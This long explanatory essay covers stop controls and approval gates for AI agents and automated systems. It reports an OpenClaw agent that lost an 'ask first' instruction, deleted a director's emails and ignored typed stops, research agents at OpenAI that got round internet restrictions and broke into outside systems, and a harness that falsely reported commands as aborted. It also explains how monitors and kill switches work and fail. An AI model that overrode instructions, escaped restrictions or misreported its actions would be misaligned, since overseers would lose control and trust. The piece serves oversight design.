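- The harness withdraws every approval request still open in that task.
- Any helper agents working on the task stop too.
- Whatever the harness later tells the model about the stop is true.
- The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct status code.

A harness should check for a stop before every tool start and every request to the model, because if it checks only once per step, a tool can still start after the stop. It also has to kill a running command and any processes that command started. It should withdraw pending approval requests too, since a clerk with an old screen open might otherwise click "approve" and send a payment after the stop.

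Joshi tried this on Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, by interrupting a 30-second command after four seconds. Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. The program then exited with a success code. This happened in all three attempts. In another run, Crewroom reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but that command also ran to the end.

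A false report of this kind can cause further harm. If a refund went through but is marked "aborted", a clerk may pay the customer again by hand. When the harness can't tell whether an action finished, it should report the outcome as unknown. Crewroom does this after a crash and tells the model to check before repeating the action.

Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and scored the results, so the tests show that this fault can occur but not how common it is. Khan's cancellation results suggest that it is widespread.

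### Starts should wait for checks, and stops should not

Failing closed is the right rule for a command that starts something but the wrong one for a stop. A database failure that blocks a conveyor belt's restart leaves the belt still, but the same failure would leave the belt moving if it blocked a stop.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes factory control software that accounts for this difference. In its example, a planner based on a language model proposes restarting a conveyor. The model takes about a second to decide, and the proposal may then wait for an operator to confirm it. Meanwhile, the operator may pause the line to clear a jam. The software therefore rechecks the restart just before releasing it, and blocks it if conditions have changed or it can't check them.

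A stop skips all of this. The software checks only that the message is in a valid format, then releases it regardless of its age or what else is waiting to use the machine. If a stop conflicts with another command, the stop takes priority. The operator's policy determines which commands count as stops, so the planner can't get a restart through by labelling it a stop.

When stops skip the queue, a restart command issued before a stop may still be waiting for its check, and if it passes, it will start the conveyor again. To prevent this, the software records the time of each stop and rejects any command to the same machine that a planner or operator decided on before the stop.

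To test this rule, D'Agati and colleagues delayed the check on a restart by 40 milliseconds and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after the restart. They ran 330 trials with each of two methods of releasing commands. Without the rule, the restart went out after the stop in 238 trials with one method and 245 with the other. With the rule, this never happened, and valid commands still went through.

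The rule can't recall a restart that has already passed its last check. The design is also meant only for everyday stops. Emergency stops go through the plant's safety equipment and never pass through this software.

A recheck can also fail because it reads an outdated copy of the facts. In another test, the operator paused the line shortly after the planner had submitted a restart. When the software checked its own copy of the line's state, 567 of 1,100 restarts took effect on a paused line. None did when the machine's controller, which held the original record, made the check as it acted. The researchers chose when the pauses came, so the 567 failures don't indicate how often this would happen in a real factory.

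The controller also needs to detect changes that someone has since reversed. When the operator paused the line and then resumed it, a controller that checked only whether the line was running carried out 285 of 1,000 restarts that dated from before the pause. A controller that compared version numbers, which go up with every change, rejected them all.

In the shop, the stop button has to work even when the approval queue or the order database is down. Pressing it should cancel every refund that the agent has decided on but the bank has not yet received, including those a clerk has already approved. Switching the agent back on is a start command, so it should wait for approval.

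### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

A developer can also tell the model in its prompt to ask before acting. This takes one sentence and no programming, but it works only while the sentence is in the model's context and the model follows it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that she ran on a Mac mini. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without asking. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

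Yue told the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". The reports are based on Yue's own posts and differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, while Goldman describes the loss of the entire inbox.

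According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the software replaces the older parts of the conversation with a summary, which can leave things out. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the size of Yue's main inbox may have triggered the compaction. That would explain why the problem didn't appear with the smaller test inbox.

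A gate in the delete tool would not have depended on the summary. Even if the agent had forgotten the instruction completely, the tool would not have deleted any email until Yue approved that deletion. Joshi recommends that the harness reload standing rules from their source after every summary. That would have kept the instruction in the model's context, but the model could still have failed to follow it.

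A typed "stop" has a similar weakness. Some harnesses hold a message sent during a task until the task ends, so it can't prevent damage done in the meantime. It is unclear whether this happened to Yue. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model receiving or following an instruction. *enclawed*, a modified version of OpenClaw, puts its pause and stop controls in the host program, so users can stop the agent in the same way without going to the computer.

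Rewording a prompt may fail to change even harmless behavior. One small model that Joshi tested tended to write its closing message twice. In ten runs, telling the model not to repeat itself made no difference. A rule in the display software removed the duplicate. Ten runs is a small sample, but the display rule works regardless of what the model writes.

Models sometimes hold back without a gate. In one of Khan's tasks, Claude looked up the details and then decided against the consequential action in 20 of 100 runs. Such caution leaves the clerk with fewer bad requests to refuse, but it guarantees nothing about the next request. The OpenClaw agent apologised to Yue and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is also only text in a conversation, and the next summary may leave it out.

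### An acceptance test

A builder can check most of this in an afternoon. The shop replaces its bank and mail server with dummies that record what they receive and when. It also replaces the model with a script that proposes the same actions each time, so the test can't pass just because the model behaved well.

| What to do | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Approve one refund. | The dummy bank receives it exactly once. |
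| Switch the gate off and try every tool that can change something. | Nothing arrives at the bank or the mail server. |
| Propose a refund and an email in one step, both needing approval. Wait ten minutes, then approve the refund and reject the email. | Nothing arrives during the wait, and afterwards only the refund arrives. |
| Submit the rejected email again, and click "approve" on the old request. | The email does not go out. |
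| Pay a refund, pause for approval later in the same step, and resume. Repeat the test with a crash and restart instead of a pause. | Each time, the bank has received one payment. |
| Press stop while a 30-second tool is running, and again while a refund awaits approval. Then try to approve that refund. | Nothing arrives after the software confirms the stop, and a minute later no process started by the agent is still running. |
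| Give the 30-second tool a three-second limit. | Nothing arrives after the software reports the timeout. |
| Disconnect the order database, request a refund, and press stop. | The refund does not go out, and the stop works immediately. |

Tests that involve parallel actions and stops need repeating because the result can depend on a few milliseconds. Joshi suggests thirty repetitions for the stops most likely to go wrong. Joshi saw one stop test fail once in ten grouped runs, and nobody could find the cause. Even after thirty passes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, so a team with more at stake should automate the test and run it hundreds of times.

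The shop should also repeat the whole test whenever it updates its framework. Khan's results apply to particular versions. The developers of some frameworks are already fixing these faults, but an update can introduce new ones.

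## Choosing the state a stop leaves behind

A stop can work as designed and still do damage. Suppose the shop's agent replaces a faulty kettle by cancelling the original order and then creating a new one. If the clerk presses stop between the two steps, the customer has no order, and nobody may notice until the customer complains. The state a stop leaves behind therefore has to stay safe for as long as people need to sort out the problem.

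### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders choose among three kinds of stop, which the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, summarises them:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

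In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. It could then hit something it would otherwise have missed. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path while it slows down. The company's arms use category 0 when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A category 1 stop needs working controls, so it is a poor choice when the controls have failed.

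Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns that cutting the power can leave a machine coasting. Sometimes people's safety also depends on the power staying on. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops, so it should lower the load first.

According to *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for emergency shutdowns, but category 2 is not. Category 2 is meant for changes of operating mode. It leaves the power on, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again.

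The standard covers machines, but software agents have close equivalents.

| Category | Machine | Software agent | Main risk for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A robot arm that has exceeded a safety limit loses power at once | Kill the agent's processes and cancel its passwords | Work is left half done |
| 1 | A crane lowers its load, then switches off | Finish or undo the current step, start nothing new, then cancel the passwords | A faulty agent can act for a little longer |
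| 2 | A robot arm holds still while an operator changes its mode | Pause the agent but keep its session, memory and passwords | The agent may start again by mistake |

For an ordinary fault, the shop would do best with the second kind of stop, which would create the customer's replacement order or restore the old one. If the shop suspects that an attacker has taken over the agent, it should use the first kind, because the attacker could also use the extra seconds. The shop can also combine the two by giving the agent ten seconds to finish and then killing it.

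### What a stop leaves undone

No kind of stop recalls an instruction that has already gone out. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. A stop also prevents further changes to customer records but doesn't correct the ones already made. The screen may show no activity while other services are still carrying out the agent's earlier instructions.

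In the refund shop, those instructions might include emails waiting on the mail server or a price change that the agent scheduled for midnight. Cancelled tasks can also keep running inside the agent's own software. So after a stop, the clerk needs a list of what the agent sent, changed and scheduled, stored where the stop won't erase it. If the clerk restarts the agent before working through that list, the agent may issue refunds based on records it corrupted before the stop.

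### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but the cars sometimes asked for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog. In some cases, the slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

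*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that videos showed several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet and society.

The confirmation request worked like a gate that fails closed, because a car that got no answer waited. Waiting is usually the cautious choice, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocking streets after an earthquake, flood or fire.

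Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But such a system can fail as it grows. Suppose 600 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 60 requests an hour, or half an hour of work, which one person can handle easily. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, there are 3,600 requests an hour, and answering them takes 30 people. The standard queueing formula doesn't predict this surge because it assumes that requests arrive independently, whereas here a single event triggered them all.

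Extra staff might not have been enough, because a car also waits when it can't reach the people who assist it remotely. Axios raised this problem and reported that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks too. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

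### What a gate should do when reviewers are overloaded

A gate that may have to wait a long time needs to come at a point where waiting is safe. A car could ask for confirmation while it still has room to pull over, and pull over if no answer comes within a few seconds. In the kettle example, the shop can ask for approval before it cancels the old order, so that the customer keeps that order while the request waits. If the shop asks after cancelling the old order but before creating the new one, a busy clerk leaves the customer without an order.

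An overloaded gate should still refuse any request that no one answers. If it let requests through once the queue got too long, an attacker could get a bad refund paid by flooding the queue with harmless requests. It is safer to reduce the number of new requests. The shop's agent could stop taking on refunds when the expected wait passes an hour and tell customers that a person will reply the next day. Waymo's pause had a similar effect, since parked cars send no requests about traffic lights.

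Requests with the same cause can often share an answer. One person who knows about the power cut could decide how all the cars should treat dark signals in the affected district, instead of answering the same question thousands of times. But a mistake in that decision affects every car.

The order in which reviewers answer requests also matters. According to the Stanford analysis, clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A reviewer who answers the oldest request first might release a car that another robotaxi is still blocking.

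Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That may well be right, since its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, Waymo doesn't report how many of those crossings involved a confirmation request, or how often the answer changed what the car did. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much protection the requests provided, or how much would be lost by making fewer of them.

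### Who can stop what, and from where

After several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency advised organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, including by restricting an agent's network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs its model. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* quotes the agency as describing this as the ability to "pull the plug".

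Killing the agent's program ends the work on that computer but may miss helper programs elsewhere. Cutting the network keeps all of these programs from reaching the bank, even if they are still running. Cutting the link to the model stops the programs from receiving new decisions, but they can still carry out old ones. A stop must not depend on the cooperation of the system being stopped. The last two measures meet this requirement if the agent has no access to the switch. The NCSC also warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them, and that organisations shouldn't rely only on the safeguards built into a model or framework.

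The agency recommended giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that soon expire. Separate passwords let a clerk stop only the faulty agent, because cancelling a password shared by all 50 agents in the refund chain would stop them all. An expiry time of 15 minutes also limits the damage if the cancellation fails. But cancelling a password may not close an open session, so the shop needs a list of every key, permission and session each agent holds.

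The chain could divide the authority to stop like this:

| What stops | Who can stop it | Where the control is | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund awaiting approval | Any clerk | The approval queue | All other work |
| One agent | Any clerk | The shop's screens and the clerk's phone | The other 49 agents |
| Refunds from every agent | Any clerk or manager | The connection to the bank | Order searches and draft replies |
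| Every agent | The manager or security officer on duty | A console on a separate network | Work that staff do by hand |

More people should be able to stop an agent than restart it. A clerk who wrongly stops refunds causes some delay, but one who wrongly restarts them may cost the shop 6,000 dollars a minute. Only the widest stop needs tighter control, because it affects every customer at once, and even then somebody with the authority to use it has to be on duty whenever the agents are running.

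Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance, from May 2026, advised organisations to decide before deploying an agent who can stop it. Gulf News adds that they should agree in advance who approves a restart. Technical staff may know how to disconnect a system but not what the interruption will affect, while business staff may know what it will affect but not how to disconnect the system.

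The location of a stop control can matter as much as the authority to use it. Summer Yue had the authority to stop the agent that was deleting her emails, but she had to run to her computer to do it. A remote stop control would have helped her, but it would fail if a power cut took down the phone network. A machine in a public place therefore also needs a control that people nearby can use, and they may be the first to see the harm. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

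A company can also stop only the systems it controls. Gulf News points out that shutting down a provider's own AI service doesn't shut down copies of the model that other people run.

### How OpenAI halts its research models

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the monitoring that followed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine what the model did and its available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

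If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like an approval gate, this rule requires people to justify continuing. But the activity continues during those 30 minutes, and unless the pause is automatic, someone still has to carry it out.

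In September, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether anyone was supposed to stop it. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Staff may have assumed that because the run hadn't stopped automatically, it didn't need to be stopped.

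In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code gets a unique number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
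3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The check is in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes often, while every request for output passes through a few standard routes in the engine. This applies complete mediation to model output. The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent answers so that the system doesn't have to look up every request afresh. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here, and OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

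A stopped job gets no more output from the model, but its program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. A script the model had already written and started could therefore continue, and stopping it would take another control, such as cutting its network access.

Most of the possible delay comes before the order to stop. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Containment has to limit the harm in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

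Control Room also fails closed, so every research job loses its model output if the service goes down. Waymo's cars likewise waited when no answer came, but waiting is a much better safe state for research than for traffic. A stalled car can block a fire engine, which is worse than the time and money lost when an experiment stalls.

### Why people hesitate to press stop

Restarting a system can take more time and work than stopping it. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused model output for research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. In August, many jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards.

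Anyone who expects that kind of cost has a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping. Suppose the clerk sees a suspicious refund total. If the alarm is real, pressing stop will save 10,000 dollars. Stopping and restarting costs the same whether the alarm is real or not, so on average it is worth pressing stop if:

chance that the alarm is real > cost of stopping and restarting ÷ loss prevented

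If the stop costs 500 dollars, the clerk should press the button whenever the chance of a real fault is more than 5 per cent. If staff have to spend two days checking unfinished refunds, at a cost of 5,000 dollars, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. Waiting until then may be reasonable, but the agent pays out 100 dollars every second the clerk waits.

Making restarts easier is therefore a safety measure. The shop could save the agent's progress regularly, keep an up-to-date list of unfinished refunds and rehearse the restart. It could also adopt a rule like OpenAI's, which spares staff the calculation by requiring them to pause unless they can show that the alarm is false. Such a rule is easier to keep if false alarms are rare. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often it uses Control Room or how many stops were due to false alarms.

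### Interventions short of a full stop

People may also hesitate because the only control they have is too drastic. In the preprint *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (July 2026), Herrmann proposes giving them less drastic controls. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the system resumes its normal work.

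One of Herrmann's examples is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees small children approaching, they can pause the car until the children have passed. If the car is about to roll over the ground around a tree, the driver can briefly take the wheel, or have the car change direction further from the tree than usual for this one manoeuvre and leave the rest to the automation.

Operators have the same options for individual decisions. When a maintenance program predicts that a pump will fail, the plant operator can reject the warning or temporarily raise the level of pressure fluctuation that triggers one. The operator can also test the new level on past cases to see whether the program would still have predicted the failures that occurred.

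Each intervention ends automatically, after a set time or a specified event, so nobody has to remember to switch the system back. Herrmann also wants the controls to show what the system is doing, suggest possible interventions and let the user reverse one that turns out badly. If users have to make the same intervention repeatedly, the organisation should change or replace the system.

In the refund shop, a clerk who noticed an unusual series of refunds could lower the agent's limit from 50 dollars to 20 until closing time and handle the larger refunds by hand. This disrupts the shop much less than stopping the agent, so the clerk could do it on weaker evidence. The examples and earlier literature Herrmann cites show that such controls are possible, but not that people use them sooner or more accurately than a stop button.

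Automatic resumption can also be dangerous, for much the same reason that category 2 stops are ruled out in an emergency. It works for the parking car because the car is sound and the children will soon be gone. If the refund agent is refunding unpaid orders because of a database fault, the lower limit will expire at closing time and the fault will still be there in the morning. When the fault is in the system itself, the stop should last until someone has found the cause and approved the restart.

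## Testing whether the people who approve or watch catch errors

Approval gates and stop buttons prevent harm only if the people operating them notice that something is wrong. Researchers can measure how often people notice by showing them an error and recording what they do. Such tests have covered programmers and airline pilots who approve actions. Evidence about people who watch a running system comes mostly from studies of attention and from accident investigations.

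### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on people who approve a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

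Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show how much testers differed. Every tester may have read about one request in seven, or one tester in seven may have read everything while the rest read nothing. A shop would want to know which, because shorter queues might help clerks who read some requests, while clerks who read nothing may need different work.

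The fall during a session is also a comparison between different groups of people, because only some testers reached 50 requests. Someone who approves without reading gets through requests faster, so a larger share of those testers may have been careless. Tiredness and habit probably explain some of the fall, but the published figures don't show how much.

The setting was artificial, and it's hard to tell which way that biased the result. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files were at risk. But people who know they're being evaluated are often more careful than usual, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default. It didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

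The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens caught far more, but half the requests they saw were bad. A clerk whose requests are nearly all good is more like Anthropic's testers.

### What people do with approval requests at work

In real projects, users of Anthropic's agent often reject its plans but refuse only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The low rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will refuse only 0.1 per cent of commands.

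Users' settings are stronger evidence that many people find the requests a burden. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python. Such a rule removes most of the gate, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

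Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a production database would count. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and may have been doing different work.

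These sessions show that harmful actions get past human approvers in ordinary use. They don't give a catch rate, because that would require a count of the harmful actions that users refused.

### A blocking alert in two hospitals

An approval gate can also do harm by holding back something good. This happened in a randomised trial in Philadelphia of an alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At the hospital where the idea for the alert began, pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it.

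In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals into two groups. One group continued to get the telephone calls, and the other got a screen that blocked the order. The screen was a "nearly" hard stop, because a clinician could still get the order through by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

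The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57 per cent of the 194 blocking alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 times the telephone group would have triggered one. The alert worked best in the first three months and steadily less well after that, but it still worked better than the telephone calls at the end.

However, four patients in the alert group got needed treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient never got it to prevent infection. Two others had their warfarin delayed, by one day and by three. The alerts involved only 52 patients, so this was about one in 13. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had earlier wondered whether it was ethical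 to deny the alert to the control group.

The trial didn't settle whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had worked out how much bleeding it prevented. But it shows how a catch rate can mislead. When a doctor gave up on a drug the patient needed, that counted as a success, and the researchers found the harm only because they checked for it every month. A shop that counts only the bad refunds its clerks stop would similarly miss a customer who is owed 10,000 dollars and doesn't get it.

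### Pilots who have to consent

Airline pilots say they prefer automation that waits for their consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots exercise that consent. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that pilots could have prevented, if they noticed it, by withholding consent or stepping in.

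*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong for the situation, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

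*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review for the US Air Force, gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already programmed for the descent. The pilot checks that the new runway has appeared but doesn't think to check whether anything was deleted. A clerk could make the same mistake when approving a request that refunds the right order but also closes the customer's account.

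Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded the controllers' instructions into the flight computer. These pilots knew less about the state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, they reacted late or looked for a fault in an autopilot that was working properly. Because they no longer entered the instructions themselves, they had apparently lost an occasion to compare the new altitude with the current one.

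Warning people to be suspicious of the automation may not be enough to make them catch errors. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots missed more conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, but also when they had low trust in the automation. People may also miss errors that are shown on the screen. In another simulator study that Olson's review cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error missed it because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

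The pilots were professionals doing familiar work, and they faced a conflict on every descent. Conflicts are much rarer on ordinary flights, so there is little reason to think pilots would catch a larger share of them there.

### Attention fades when nothing happens

Unlike an approver, someone watching a screen has to notice without a prompt that a decision is needed. People get worse at this quite quickly, missing more of the rare signals they are looking for as a session goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

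In the much-cited paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on this research to say that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it.

Someone also has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plant managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

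People can also become complacent, though this happens more slowly. When a system has worked well for months, they expect it to keep working and give it less attention. More breaks won't necessarily solve the problem, because a rested clerk can still be complacent.

Even an attentive watcher may be unable to tell whether a computer's decisions are right. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge argued that the operator can then judge only whether the results look acceptable. The clerk watching the refund total is making this kind of judgment, and will miss any fault that leaves the total looking normal.

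### Overseers who are out of practice

Bainbridge's best-known argument is about what happens after someone notices a fault. She argues that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate, usually the rare and difficult cases.

The operator needs more skill than usual to handle such a case, because something is wrong with the process and the normal actions may not work. But physical skills and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both fade without use. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over. If the plant then behaves oddly, they will find it hard to tell whether the fault is in the plant or in their own handling of it.

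An operator who has only been watching also lacks a picture of what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds can't do that, and will act on very little information.

The problem can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never learn how. In the refund shop, a clerk who spent years deciding refunds knows what a suspicious order looks like, but one hired only to watch the agent may not, and so may lack the skill to decide whether to press the stop button.

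Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general problem-solving as well as set responses. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

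The paper uses earlier findings about memory, skill and attention to make an argument about process plants and cockpits, and contains no new experiment. Its conclusion is still a problem for anyone who promotes automation as a way to save on staff, because the systems that need human help least often may need the most spending on training.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, combines the car's data and video of the operator into a timeline. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when the timeline starts.

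| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove on normally | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, but held back its response for one second | Still looking down |
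| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Braked |

Uber's software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It also discarded the record of an object's movement each time it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the data it needed to predict the woman's path. By the time it detected the danger, only emergency braking could have prevented the crash. Uber had designed the system not to brake that hard in such a case and to rely on the operator to intervene.

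The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. They said the probable cause was that a mobile phone had distracted the operator. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency.

The operator habitually looked away from the road. She was looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which must have made it seem safe to look away.

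About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. That takeover may have been easier than an emergency one, but it suggests that she could act promptly on an alert. In the crash, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, because the software didn't detect its own error sooner. An operator who has learned to wait for alerts gives no protection against errors that the software detects too late.

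Uber could have learned before the crash how often its operator looked away by watching half an hour of footage from the camera inside the car. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, the company's policy was to check logs and footage at random, but it couldn't produce records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use.

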